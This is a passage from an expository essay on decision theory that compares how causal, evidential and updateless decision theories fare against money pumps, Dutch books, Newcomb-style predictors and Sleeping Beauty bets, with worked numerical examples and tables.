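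Some critics say that the past can change what an outcome is worth. In Machina's example, a mother tosses a coin to decide whether her son or her daughter, Abigail, gets a gift. Abigail wins, and the mother refuses to toss again because her son has already had his chance. Gustafsson agrees that she is rational, but he includes fairness in the description of the outcomes, so that she prefers "Abigail gets the gift fairly" to "Abigail gets the gift unfairly". Both descriptions concern what happens if she acts now, so she can have this preference and still obey separability.

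The trader could similarly say that she dislikes "A for $1, when I could have had it for nothing". Gustafsson thinks fairness is worth caring about for its own sake but avoiding money pumps isn't. Without a limit like this, people could redescribe any sequence of choices to make it look rational. But he then needs a view about what it is rational to care about, which goes beyond requiring preferences to fit together. We can't get that view from money pumps, because we need it to decide whether someone has really been pumped.

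Resolute choosers accept that the past is fixed but say that a plan can still give them a reason to act. The Allais chooser could plan to refuse both of the dealer's offers, carry out the plan, and keep her dollar. Gustafsson has a different reply for each account of how she would do this:

| How the plan affects her after a white ball | Gustafsson's reply |
|---|---|
| She prefers the million but plays the gamble | It is irrational to choose against what she prefers, all things considered |
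| Her preference changes to fit the plan | She has escaped by giving up the preferences he was criticizing |
| She is no longer able to take the million | She had a way to bind herself, which the original series of offers didn't include |
| She cares about keeping to her plans | A past decision doesn't by itself give her a reason to stick to it |

The second reply is the most awkward for a resolute chooser, because it counts her escape as evidence for Gustafsson's conclusion. The first is less decisive, because it assumes that her preferences at the moment of choice are the right standard. Rabinowicz takes an intermediate position and holds that a person should consider only plans she expects to carry out if she adopts them. On this view, someone with enough self-control can be resolute, but someone without it isn't irrational for planning around her weakness.

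Thoma objects that the pump relies on two different standards. We predict that the Allais chooser would take the million by supposing that she should pursue the best prospect open to her at the time, but we call the lost dollar a failure by judging her against the prospects that were open at the start. She was right to pay by the first standard. By the second, she should have refused the million, and then she would have had no reason to pay. Gustafsson replies that rational people can meet both standards, and that the standards conflict only for people who violate expected utility theory, which is what he set out to show. But this reply persuades only someone who already accepts both standards. A resolute chooser accepts only the second. A time-slice theorist accepts only the first, and so can agree with Gustafsson about separability and still deny that the lost dollar shows anything wrong.

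Defenders of updateless choice can explain more directly why a branch that can no longer happen should matter. In counterfactual mugging, you can't get the $10,000 once the coin has landed tails, but whether you *would* have got it on heads still depends on how you choose. If that dependence is a reason to pay, separability is false, and the agent who rejects separability does better on average, as judged before the toss, which supports the reflective test.

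The dealer in Gustafsson's pumps doesn't predict anything, so the agent's choice on one branch doesn't affect the other branches in this way. Even so, an agent that chose the best policy in advance and followed it would refuse both offers in the Allais case and keep its dollar, without having to obey Independence. So someone who defends the reflective test by appealing to updateless choice can't also use this pump to show that the Allais preferences are irrational.

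Another objection is that money pumps assume an agent without memory. The woman with the two job offers can avoid a pay cut by remembering what she has turned down and refusing anything worse. Gustafsson's agents do remember their past choices, but he denies that past choices give them a reason to choose one thing over another when those choices no longer affect what they can get. If she treats her policy as a habit that happens to protect her, he can accept that she will never lose money and still say that her preferences are irrational, because she could drop the habit without making a mistake. To answer him, she has to say that it would be irrational to take the lower-paid teaching job after giving up the better one, even though she likes it no less than the nursing job she has.

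## Whether causal and evidential decision theory pass the two tests

Most of the people who lost money in the earlier cases had unusual preferences or planned to change their beliefs oddly. But followers of CDT and EDT can reject their own plans even if they care only about money, conditionalize on everything they learn and obey Independence. This is because they also have to decide how to treat the evidence that their own choices provide.

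### Two questions to ask in advance

Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that it will face Newcomb's problem on Friday, and that the predictor will examine it on Wednesday. The decision theorist Abram Demski points out that we can ask the agent two questions about Friday. If we ask whether it would like someone to step in on Friday and make it take only the opaque box, it will say no, because the predictor will already have acted and the intervention would cost it $1,000. If we ask whether it would like to commit itself on Monday to taking only the opaque box, it will say yes, because the predictor will notice the commitment on Wednesday and put $1 million in that box.

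In Newcomb's problem, CDT is dynamically consistent if that means the agent has no wish to change its later act while holding everything else fixed, but not if it means the agent has no wish to precommit. Demski finds the precommitment definition more useful, because a CDT agent would bind itself in advance if it could.

Yudkowsky claimed that every dynamically inconsistent agent is reflectively inconsistent, but that some reflectively inconsistent agents are dynamically consistent. If we define dynamic consistency by intervention, a CDT agent is an example of the second kind, since it is dynamically consistent in Newcomb's problem but would still rewrite itself before the prediction. If we define it by precommitment, the claim is true almost by definition, since an agent that wants to bind its later choice fails the reflective test. The tests can then differ only when an agent wants to change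 how it chooses rather than what it chooses, as with the Alphabetical Box. Schwarz's definition compares the plans an agent would choose with the plans it could carry out. An example with a coin that Schwarz describes makes Yudkowsky's claim look false on that definition.

### When EDT agents keep to their plans

An EDT agent doesn't need to precommit in Newcomb's problem, because on Monday it already wants to take one box on Friday, and it does so when Friday comes.

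Demski argues that EDT agents are dynamically consistent whenever payoffs depend only on the acts an agent performs, and not on what it would have done in other circumstances. An act then changes the payoffs only on the branch of the decision tree where the agent performs it. When the agent plans ahead, the act adds to the plan's expected value whatever the act will be worth on that branch, multiplied by the chance of reaching the branch. Suppose the agent has a 0.5 chance of meeting Newcomb's predictor. Beforehand, taking one box adds 0.5 × $990,000 = $495,000, and taking both adds 0.5 × $11,000 = $5,500. Both figures are half what they will be if the agent meets the predictor, so it prefers taking one box both beforehand and at the time.

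The argument doesn't cover cases in which what the agent would do on one branch affects another:

- *Counterfactual mugging* and *Parfit's hitchhiker*, where EDT agents refuse to pay.
- *Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.* Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, note that an EDT agent would pay to commit itself to one box before it looks, but takes both after looking.
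- *XOR blackmail.* A woman fears that termites have done $1 million of damage to her house. An honest predictor asks her for $1,000, and explains that it sends this letter only if exactly one of two things is true: she has termites, or she will pay. An EDT agent pays, because paying would be good news about the house. But paying does nothing about termites, and before the letter came she would have wanted to be someone who refuses.

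In all these cases the EDT agent would accept a free offer to decide differently, so it fails the reflective test too.

### Betting on your own acts

Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* uses a story called *Death in Damascus*. A man learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow and has already predicted, perfectly, which city he will be in. He can stay in Damascus or run. Whichever act he expects to choose, the other looks better, so a CDT agent ends up giving each a probability of 1/2. Nothing he does can change where Death is waiting, so he thinks either act gives him an even chance of survival.

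While he is deciding, a bookie offers him a bet that costs 1 unit and pays 3 if he survives. By his causal expectations, the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = +0.5, so he takes it. Once he has acted, he knows that the prediction was right and that he will die. The bookie now offers him 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if he survives, and he accepts because he expects never to have to pay. The two payments for surviving cancel out, so he loses 0.5 whether he lives or dies.

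He can foresee all this and still lose, because the bookie, like the one Skyrms described, will make the later offer whether or not he accepts the earlier one.

| | Dies | Survives | Expected value while deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the bet, then the later offer | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Takes only the later offer | +0.5 | −2.5 | −1 |
| Takes neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

He would like to take neither, but he knows that he'll accept the later offer, so he chooses the sure loss.

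Demski later extended the argument to any problem in which the two theories value an act differently. Let edt(a) be the value the agent expects on learning that it does a, and cdt(a) the value it expects doing a to bring about. The bookie sells the agent a ticket that is valid only if it does a. If edt(a) is the higher, the ticket pays the value of the outcome minus cdt(a), and if edt(a) is the lower, it pays cdt(a) minus the value of the outcome. Before the decision, the ticket is worth

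P(a) × |edt(a) − cdt(a)|.

If this is above zero, the agent will pay 2d for the ticket for some small enough d. While the agent is deciding what to do, the bookie offers to buy the ticket back for d. If the agent considers doing a, it expects an outcome worth cdt(a), so the ticket seems worth nothing. If it considers doing anything else, the ticket is void. The agent therefore sells in either case and loses d overall.

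Suppose a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem thinks there is a 0.1 chance that it will take one box, and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. The chance that the million is there is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108, so the expected value of taking one box is $108,000 under CDT and $990,000 under EDT. The difference between these values is $882,000, so the ticket is worth 0.1 × $882,000 = $88,200. The agent buys it for $2,000 and sells it back for $1,000, losing $1,000.

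An agent that foresaw the sale wouldn't buy the ticket, but the bookie can get round this as he did in Damascus. If the agent refuses, he comes back during the decision and offers it $1,000 to *issue* him the same ticket. The agent will accept, since the ticket will then seem worthless. Beforehand, it expects issuing the ticket to cost it $88,200 − $1,000 = $87,200, so it would rather buy the ticket and lose $1,000.

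### Knowing what you will do

These bets depend on the agent giving the act a positive probability. If the agent is sure that it will take both boxes, a ticket on taking one is worthless from the start. The theories also agree on the value of an act that the agent is certain to perform, so in this case taking both boxes is worth $11,000 under either theory. A defender of CDT can say that a competent agent works out what it will do and so never buys the ticket.

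Demski replies that real agents are rarely certain of their own acts, and that a decision theory should also give good advice to agents who don't reliably follow it. Defenders of CDT use such agents in their own examples. People whose genes make them chew gum are hardly following a decision theory. Being certain of his own act doesn't help the man in Damascus either, because once he is sure he'll stay, he has a reason to run.

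Alex Mennen objects that it matters why an act has a positive probability. Some learning programs try every available act with a small fixed probability, even when it looks bad. For them, the ticket is insurance against being made to take one box. Such a program sells the ticket back only as part of the act it prefers, and the ticket is worthless when it performs that act. When it has to take one box, it still has the ticket, so it avoids a sure loss. Demski agrees, but says that CDT still gives the program bad advice, because for each act it might perform, CDT ranks doing it and selling the ticket above doing it and keeping the ticket. This is a weaker charge than a Dutch book, which requires a sure loss.

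Another objector asked about an agent that would take the worse of two paths only if a cosmic ray disrupted it. A bet large enough to tempt the agent down that path would give it an ordinary reason to take it, so taking it would no longer be evidence of a cosmic ray. Demski answered by making the bets too small to change the agent's choice, which reduces its loss to less than a millionth of a unit. He says the amount a bookie can extract shrinks with the probability of the act, so the argument has little practical force against an agent that is nearly certain what it will do. He concludes that an agent's causal and evidential expectations should agree about any act it might perform, not that we should all adopt EDT.

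Some defenders of EDT have sought a similar agreement by arguing that EDT recommends the same act as CDT. Ellery Eells argued that whatever the predictor detects in a rational agent must affect the agent's choice through its beliefs and desires. Once the agent knows what those are, its choice gives it no further evidence about what is in the boxes, so an EDT agent also takes both. Skyrms showed that an agent whose deliberation moves towards whichever act currently looks better can get stuck before this point, still unsure what it will do. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes plausible forms of deliberation that don't get stuck, and finds that the theories then conflict only when the agent expects not to be fully effective. But an EDT agent that ends up taking both boxes would have wanted to commit itself to one box before the prediction, so it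 now fails the precommitment test, as a CDT agent does.

### Two boxes for a dollar each

CDT agents win less than EDT agents in Newcomb's problem, but they don't lose money, since they wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe an offer on which CDT agents do lose money to a seller. The seller has two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer can buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both think her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

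Any box the buyer chooses has a 0.25 chance of containing $3, so buying one loses him $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average. An EDT agent therefore buys nothing. A CDT agent uses the probabilities he had before deciding. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller expected him to buy nothing, box 1 or box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or higher. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

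The seller doesn't need to be very good at predicting. If she were right 55 per cent of the time, she could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. At least one box would still seem worth $1.05 or more, but the one he bought would contain 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945 on average.

To turn this into a sure loss, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and sells the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers not to come back if the buyer pays her $0.20. Like the Allais chooser who paid a dealer to stay away, he pays because he foresees that he will otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average. He could have kept the $0.20 by refusing both offers.

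The buyer would still lose money if the seller knew no more than he did, because an outsider could make the prediction, fill the boxes and give them to her unopened. He would also still pay if he followed EDT on Monday, as long as he expected to follow CDT on Tuesday.

The buyer might toss a coin on Tuesday to make his choice unpredictable. But if the seller can see that he is tossing a coin, she can empty the boxes whenever he does, which gives a CDT agent a reason not to toss one. If the buyer is a deterministic program whose code she has read, he can't be unpredictable at all.

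A defender of CDT could also say that this is another dynamic inconsistency, like wanting to commit to one box before Newcomb's predictor acts and taking both afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the change is justified in Newcomb's problem because the agent loses its causal influence over the box. EDT agents can defend themselves in the same way when the boxes are transparent, since their choice stops being evidence about the contents once they have seen them. The buyer has no such justification, because the prediction is already in the past on Monday and he learns nothing new before Tuesday. His view changes only because on Monday he treats Tuesday's choice as something to predict, and on Tuesday he treats it as something to decide.

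If he instead followed the policy that CDT would pick on Monday, he would keep the $0.20, because refusing both offers is better than paying it, whatever the boxes contain. But he would still buy a box and lose $0.25 on average. The change also has odd effects in other cases. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines the agent on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the agent follows the policy it would have committed itself to before its first decision, it takes one box. If there were no peppermint, its first decision would come on Saturday, and it would take both boxes.

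Alternatively, the buyer could judge each box by the worst of several probabilities he takes seriously. He would then buy neither box and could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that a CDT agent should buy a box. He thinks an option is rational only if it still looks best once you have chosen it, and none of the buyer's options does. Once the buyer has chosen one box, the other looks better, and once he has decided to buy nothing, both boxes probably have money in them. So the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't predict what he will end up doing, he profits on average and has no reason to pay on Monday. If she can, none of his options is stable, and he should pay the $0.20 only if he expects to buy a box irrationally. On this view CDT doesn't license a sure loss, but the buyer gets no advice about what to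 do on Tuesday.

### Newcomb Insurance

CDT agents take both boxes because taking only one would leave them worse off, whatever the predictor did. Ahmed, who defends EDT, argues that the same reasoning should apply to sequences of choices. He describes a case, *Newcomb Insurance*, in which a CDT agent makes two choices that she knows in advance will together leave her worse off than another pair would.

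In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that one. After she chooses, but before she sees what is inside, she has to bet on whether the prediction was right. She wins $25 or loses $75 if she bets that it was right, and wins $75 or loses $25 if she bets that it was wrong. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz adds the option of tossing a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor can foresee that the agent will toss the coin, but not how it will land.

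| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet it was right | $75 on average | −$25 on average |
| Toss, bet it was wrong | $125 on average | $25 on average |

When she has to bet, she is confident that the predictor foresaw her choice, so she bets that it was right. She already knows she will bet this way when she chooses between the boxes. She expects $125 from taking one box and only $25 from taking both, so she takes one box and then bets that the prediction was right. But taking both and betting that it was wrong would have left her $50 better off in either column.

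Ahmed concludes that CDT agents have lost their reason for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz disagrees and, like Hedden, compares the CDT agent at her two choices to two prisoners who both defect. He argues that she can't control both choices at once, and that she does as well as she can at each one.

Now suppose she could pick a whole plan. She couldn't settle on taking one box, because she would then expect the $100 to be there and prefer to take both boxes and bet that the prediction was wrong. If she settled on that plan instead, she would expect an empty box and prefer to take one. Her only stable plan is to toss the coin and bet that the prediction was wrong. The predictor can't foresee the toss, so both columns are equally likely and she can expect (0.5 × $125) + (0.5 × $25) = $75.

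She fails Schwarz's test of dynamic consistency in both directions, because she can't carry out the plan she would choose and wouldn't choose the plan she carries out. But she expects $125 from making the choices one at a time and $75 from choosing a plan, because the predictor is more likely to leave $100 for someone who can't control both choices. If someone offered her that control for free before the prediction, she should turn it down. So in this problem she has no reason to bind herself even though she is dynamically inconsistent, contrary to Yudkowsky's claim.

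### Choosing, implementing and continuing a plan

The results depend on which version of CDT an agent follows. Schwarz thinks any sensible version lets you choose an option only if it has the highest causal expected value, supposing that you choose it. *Permissive* CDT lets you choose any option that meets this condition. *Best-equilibrium* CDT, which Schwarz favours, lets you choose only the best of these options. The agent with the coin followed the best-equilibrium version. Permissive CDT would also have let her toss the coin as planned.

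Much of the literature is instead about whether a plan is *continuable*, meaning that an agent who has carried out the first part could still choose the rest.

| | Permissive CDT | Best-equilibrium CDT |
|---|---|---|
| If a plan is choosable, it is implementable | Yes, apart from some unusual cases | No |
| If a plan is choosable, it is continuable | Yes | No |
| If a plan is implementable, it is choosable | No | No |

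Permissive CDT lets an agent continue a plan she has started, because she learns nothing unexpected along the way. If the plan was best on the supposition that she would follow it, the rest is still best on that supposition after she has done the first part. The unusual cases arise when she doesn't know which of several equally good options her later self would pick. But permissive CDT doesn't meet the full definition of dynamic consistency, because it lets her take one box and bet that the prediction was right, a combination she couldn't choose as a plan.

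Schwarz shows how best-equilibrium CDT can abandon a plan halfway. An agent can press one button and then a second. If a predictor expected her to press only the first, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 otherwise. If it expected anything else, she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. At the start, pressing both is the only stable plan. If she settled on pressing only the first, she would expect $12 but see that pressing neither would get her $15. Once she has pressed the first button, however, she can no longer press neither, so stopping there is also stable. She stops, because stopping is worth $12 and pressing both is worth $10.

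Schwarz doubts that this is a serious fault. If it would be irrational to carry out a plan, he sees no reason why an agent should keep the same attitude to it while carrying it out.

### Sixty dollars to change boxes

*Escaping the Cycle* (Gallow 2022) gives a case that is harder to excuse. A man chooses one of three boxes, A, B and C. A predictor has put nothing in the box it expected him to end up with, $100 in the next box (B follows A, C follows B, and A follows C), and a bill for $100 in the remaining box. Whichever box he ends up with, there is an 80 per cent chance that the predictor expected that box, and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two that the predictor expected it instead.

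Suppose he chooses A. He then gets the chance to swap it for B for $60, while C is no longer available. Let a be his probability of keeping A. The chances that the predictor expected A, B and C are then 0.1 + 0.7a, 0.8 − 0.7a and 0.1, so

value of keeping A = −$100 × (0.8 − 0.7a) + $100 × 0.1 = $70a − $70

value of swapping = $100 × (0.1 + 0.7a) − $100 × 0.1 − $60 = $70a − $60.

Swapping is better by $10 whatever a is, so a CDT agent pays. If he had started with B, he would have paid to swap it for C, and if he had started with C, he would have paid to swap it for A. Each box is worth $0 on average, so he loses an average of $60. He could have had the same box for free by choosing it at the start and keeping it.

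Under CDT, the man resembles the cyclic trader. When offered only two boxes, he prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, although all he wants is money. Gallow, who accepts what CDT implies about each pair, replies that C is relevant to the choice between A and B because it gives the man a new reason to favour A over B, since A beats C and C beats B. This answers the complaint that his choices between pairs don't fit his choice among three, but he still loses the $60.

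The usual defence of CDT agents who end up poorer is that the predictor gave them worse opportunities. Gallow thinks this defence fails here, because someone who never paid to swap would do better with the same boxes. He compares the loss to a tragedy of the commons, in which herders who each act sensibly ruin the pasture they share. The man's earlier and later selves likewise each choose rationally, but neither can bind the other. Hedden would presumably agree with this account.

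Schwarz objects that a tragedy of the commons never arises when everyone cares only about the total good, and the man wants the same money at both stages. He thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is never wrong. If it expects a CDT agent to choose A and swap it for B, it puts the $100 bill in A. If it expects an EDT agent to choose A and keep it, it leaves A empty. So the set-up does favour people who don't swap. But a defender of the reflective test can agree and say that this is a good reason to be someone who doesn't swap.

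The only stable attitude to whole plans here is indecision among the three that don't involve swapping. Schwarz says this leaves the agent with no choosable plan, so strictly speaking the agent doesn't break the rule about continuing one. But in a discussion with Gallow under an earlier post, Schwarz called the case worrying.

### What EDT agents will pay for

Arntzenius argues that EDT violates desire reflection. Gallow gives the example of a woman choosing a box for a poor orphan called Oliver. A predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time has predicted which box she will take. If it predicted L, it put $100 in L and $110 in M. If it predicted M, it put nothing in L and $10 in M. By EDT, L is worth 0.9 × $100 = $90, and M is worth 0.1 × $110 + 0.9 × $10 = $20, so she intends to take L.

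Oliver can see into both boxes, and he begs her to take M. If he told her what was in them, she could still take L, but she knows that she would take M whatever he said. That prospect is worth only $20 to her now, so she would rather not know. If the producers of the game charge $60 to keep him quiet, she will pay it out of Oliver's winnings, because $90 − $60 is more than $20.

Desire reflection, in Schwarz's formula, concerns how much an agent values a single thing. The complaint about Oliver rests on a principle about comparisons, that an agent who would prefer M whatever she learned should prefer M now. Schwarz points out in *Preference Reflection* that this principle can't hold for preferences that rank options by how good the news of taking them would be. M is better by $10 whichever prediction the predictor made, but the favourable prediction is much more likely given that she takes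 L. The same arithmetic produces Simpson's paradox, in which a treatment does better in each group of patients but worse overall because the groups use it in different proportions. An EDT agent can therefore reject the principle, though Schwarz finds it so plausible as a principle about choice that he counts this against EDT.

Ahmed and Huw Price, whom Oesterheld and Conitzer cite, defend the difference between the earlier and later points of view on the grounds that the woman's choice is evidence about what the boxes contain only before Oliver speaks. CDT agents give much the same justification for wanting to commit themselves before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, so they can't easily object to this defense.

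Ahmed also has a direct counterexample to the principle about comparisons. Before a battle, a soldier can spend his money on armour or on drink, and he should buy the armour. Suppose a time-traveller tells him whether he will survive. If he is going to die, the armour looks like a waste of money, and if he is going to live, he doesn't seem to need it. So he would prefer drink whatever he learned. Schwarz replies that if the soldier knows he will die and decides against armour, he should think it quite likely that armour would have saved him, and so regret his decision. People who disagree about Newcomb's problem will probably disagree about the soldier in the same way.

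EDT agents can also end up poorer than some CDT agents. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes a game in which a player sees how a fair coin landed and says "Up" or "Down". A demon who has predicted her strategy then guesses how the coin landed. If her strategy is to say the same word either way, the demon has to guess at random.

| Coin | She says | Payoff if the demon guesses right | Payoff if it guesses wrong |
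|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 28 | 40 |
| Tails | Down | 44 | 0 |

After heads, everyone says "Up". After tails, an EDT agent says "Down", because she expects 44 from "Down", which the demon will have predicted and so understood, and an average of 34 from "Up". The demon can therefore always infer heads from "Up", so she never gets the 400. Her average is 42. A player who follows Gallow's own version of CDT says "Up" both times and averages (40 + 400 + 28 + 40) / 4 = 127. Before the toss, the EDT agent would have preferred that policy.

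Weatherson argues that asking which agents end up richer amounts to asking which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start, and that neither CDT nor EDT requires an agent to choose by that standard. So he thinks a defender of EDT can't consistently use that standard against CDT. He leaves open whether people who evaluate policies can use it. He isn't arguing for CDT, whose followers still earn less in Newcomb's problem.

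### Sleeping Beauty

In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, whether a bookie can exploit Beauty's credence depends on which decision theory she follows. Experimenters put her to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget the first awakening before the second. *Halfers* think that when she wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/2, and *thirders* think it should be 1/3.

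Suppose she is a thirder who follows EDT. Each time she wakes, a bookie offers her a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads. She reasons that if the coin landed tails, she will choose the same way at both awakenings and win $2, so the bet is worth (2/3 × $2) − (1/3 × $3) = +$0.33. She has counted the extra awakening twice, once in her credence and once in her winnings. The forum post *operationalizing fdt* notes that this leads her to bet on tails at odds of 4 to 1. If on Sunday she also made an even bet of $2.50 on heads, she loses $0.50 however the coin landed.

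A thirder who follows CDT counts only the bet in front of her, which she values at (2/3 × $1) − (1/3 × $3) = −$0.33, so she turns it down. Korzukhin (2020), in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, constructs a book against her in a more general version of the puzzle. Christopher Hitchcock had already found one against halfers who follow CDT, so Korzukhin concludes that a bookie can exploit a CDT agent whichever credence she has. He argues that this is because CDT lets outcomes that the agent knows are impossible affect her decision. Briggs had given a book against thirders who follow EDT, and Conitzer has since used a variant of Sleeping Beauty to argue that EDT agents are also dynamically inconsistent, including the halfers who had seemed safe.

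## Which earlier standpoint a plan should be judged from

Before the toss in Weatherson's game, the EDT agent would have preferred a policy that it doesn't follow afterwards. This kind of criticism judges a choice from an earlier standpoint, but the agent may have had different beliefs at different earlier times. The definitions of the two tests don't specify which time counts or how much the agent should know by then.

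Consistency also doesn't guarantee sensible beliefs, as the Monty Hall contestant showed. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) proves that an agent that maximizes expected utility is dynamically consistent if and only if it updates like a Bayesian with some view of how its evidence arises, whether or not that view is correct. Suppose a man has credence 0.5 that he is ill and takes a test that is right 90 per cent of the time. He plans to move to 0.6 if the result is positive and 0.4 if it is negative, and he does. He is dynamically consistent because he updates like a Bayesian who thinks the test is right only 60 per cent of the time.

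*Reflective Bayesianism* (Demski 2021) describes a reasoner that never recovers from a bad prior. It watches flips of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads two times in three and that it lands heads one time in three. If it starts evenly split, each head doubles the odds on the first hypothesis and each tail halves them, so the odds swing back and forth forever. Whenever heads are three ahead, the odds are 8 to 1, and its credence in heads on the next flip is (8/9 × 2/3) + (1/9 × 1/3) = 0.63. Staying evenly split would give the right credence, 0.5, but the reasoner would have to stop conditionalizing. Because it ruled out a fair coin from the start, it expects to do best by continuing to conditionalize.

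### How far back to go

An agent that binds itself today commits to the plan that is best by its current beliefs. That plan can differ greatly from the one an updateless agent would follow, because an updateless agent judges plans by the beliefs it had before it saw any evidence.

Suppose a program starts with credence 0.2 that a rich donor exists. If he doesn't exist, a collector will ask the program for $1,000. If he does, he will read the program's code and give it $10,000, provided that it would pay the collector *however strong its evidence that there is no donor*. At the start, being a program that pays has an expected value of 0.2 × $10,000 − 0.8 × $1,000 = $1,200. As the program then learns more about the world, its credence that the donor exists keeps falling.

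| When the program judges the policy | Credence in the donor | Value of being a program that pays |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.2 | +$1,200 |
| After a month of reading | 0.05 | −$450 |
| Today | 0.001 | −$989 |

An updateless program pays the collector, but a program that waited a month before binding itself would have bound itself to refuse. The updateless program could have adopted a policy of refusing once the evidence was strong enough, but by its starting beliefs that would have meant giving up a 0.2 chance of $10,000. If its programmer had set that chance at 0.05, it would refuse. Nothing the program learned later could change what it does in either case.

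The test of reflective consistency doesn't obviously favour the updateless program. A program that chooses by its current beliefs has no reason today to become one that pays, because paying is a terrible policy by those beliefs. The updateless program has no reason to change either, because it still judges policies by its starting beliefs. A defender of updateless choice can reply that the first program would have failed the test at the start, when it would have wanted to bind itself to pay. If an agent has to pass the test at every moment of its existence, it has to judge policies by its earliest beliefs.

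It isn't clear why we should judge a plan from the start of the agent's existence and no earlier. Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, describes the strongest form of the updateless view, which judges plans from before the agent existed, since someone may have reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. From that standpoint, the agent knows nothing about the universe except what it could work out by pure reason. Wyeth thinks consistency is no longer a sensible ideal there. People who start with different but reasonable priors can usually expect the evidence to bring their beliefs together, and an updateless agent gives up that protection.

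Wyeth's alternative, which he calls "Son of EDT", is an EDT agent that uses everything it knows now to choose policies for its own future, and rewrites itself when that looks best. It should do well in Newcomb's problem if it sees the problem coming, which he considers a reasonable condition. But if it can rewrite itself as soon as it starts running, it may lock in its ignorance just as an updateless agent does. Wyeth hopes it would need to do a lot of mathematics before deciding to rewrite itself, and would know more by then. He also gives up on finding a rule that approves of itself, since EDT is only the starting point and nobody can predict what the agent will become. He thinks there may be no tidy general theory to find.

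Statisticians have a similar problem when they choose a rule before seeing their data. One popular criterion, minimax regret, selects the rule whose worst possible shortfall is smallest. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) treats such a rule as the best policy for someone with a particular "least favourable" prior, then updates that prior on the data to see whether following the rule still makes sense. In problems about choosing treatments and combining evidence, it often doesn't. The earlier standpoint here may not be anyone's real opinion, which makes it harder to see why a doctor who has the data should defer to it.

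### When the coin is a piece of arithmetic

Thinking also changes beliefs, even without new evidence. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi. If the digit is even, the predictor asks you for $100. If it is odd, the predictor gives you $1,000, but only if you would have paid had it been even. Before you work out the digit, you consider odd and even equally likely, so being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450. You then calculate the digit and find that it is even.

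Before the toss, an ordinary coin could have landed heads, but there was never a time when the digit could have been odd. The standard theory of probability doesn't even allow you to be unsure about it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain why in *Logical Induction* (2016). If A implies B, the axioms require you to be at least as confident of B as of A. Every mathematical truth follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so you must be at least as sure of the digit as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer note in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) that the dominant theories of rational choice assume an agent can do every relevant computation. Such an agent has no earlier standpoint from which the digit was uncertain.

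Real reasoners do have such standpoints, but too many of them. Suppose the predictor picks a hundred-digit number. If it isn't prime, the predictor asks you for $100. If it is prime, you get $10,000, but only if you would have paid had it not been prime. If p is your credence that the number is prime, being someone who pays has an expected value of $10,000p − $100(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/101. About one number in 230 of that size is prime, so the expected value is negative if you know only the number's size, but a little thought about the number can change p.

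| What you have worked out | Chance that the number is prime | Value of being someone who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Only its size | 1 in 230 | −$56 |
| It ends in 7, so 2 and 5 don't divide it | 1 in 92 | +$10 |
| Its digits add up to a number that 3 doesn't divide | 1 in 61 | +$64 |
| It fails a full test for primes | 0 | −$100 |

An agent should refuse if it doesn't think at all, pay if it glances at the last digit, and refuse again if it finishes the calculation. No line in the table marks the point before the agent "knew the answer", because each step gives it part of the answer. Going back to complete ignorance of arithmetic doesn't help either, since the agent needs arithmetic to compare the policies. Demski raises this difficulty in the replies to *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), a short forum post. He wants the agent to be ignorant enough to pay but still able to understand the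 problem, so that it doesn't act randomly, and he sees no natural place to draw that line.

One participant tries to draw the line by proof length. The agent considers only short proofs, the predictor can use medium ones, and settling the mathematical question takes a long one. The agent can prove that paying costs $100 on one answer and earns $10,000 on the other. It finds no short proof that refusing does better, so it pays. But the participant admits this approach is flawed because the agent can't prove that the question is hard. For all the agent can show, a medium proof might settle the question, in which case the predictor might reward every agent whatever it did. So the agent pays only because it can't work out what refusing would lead to.

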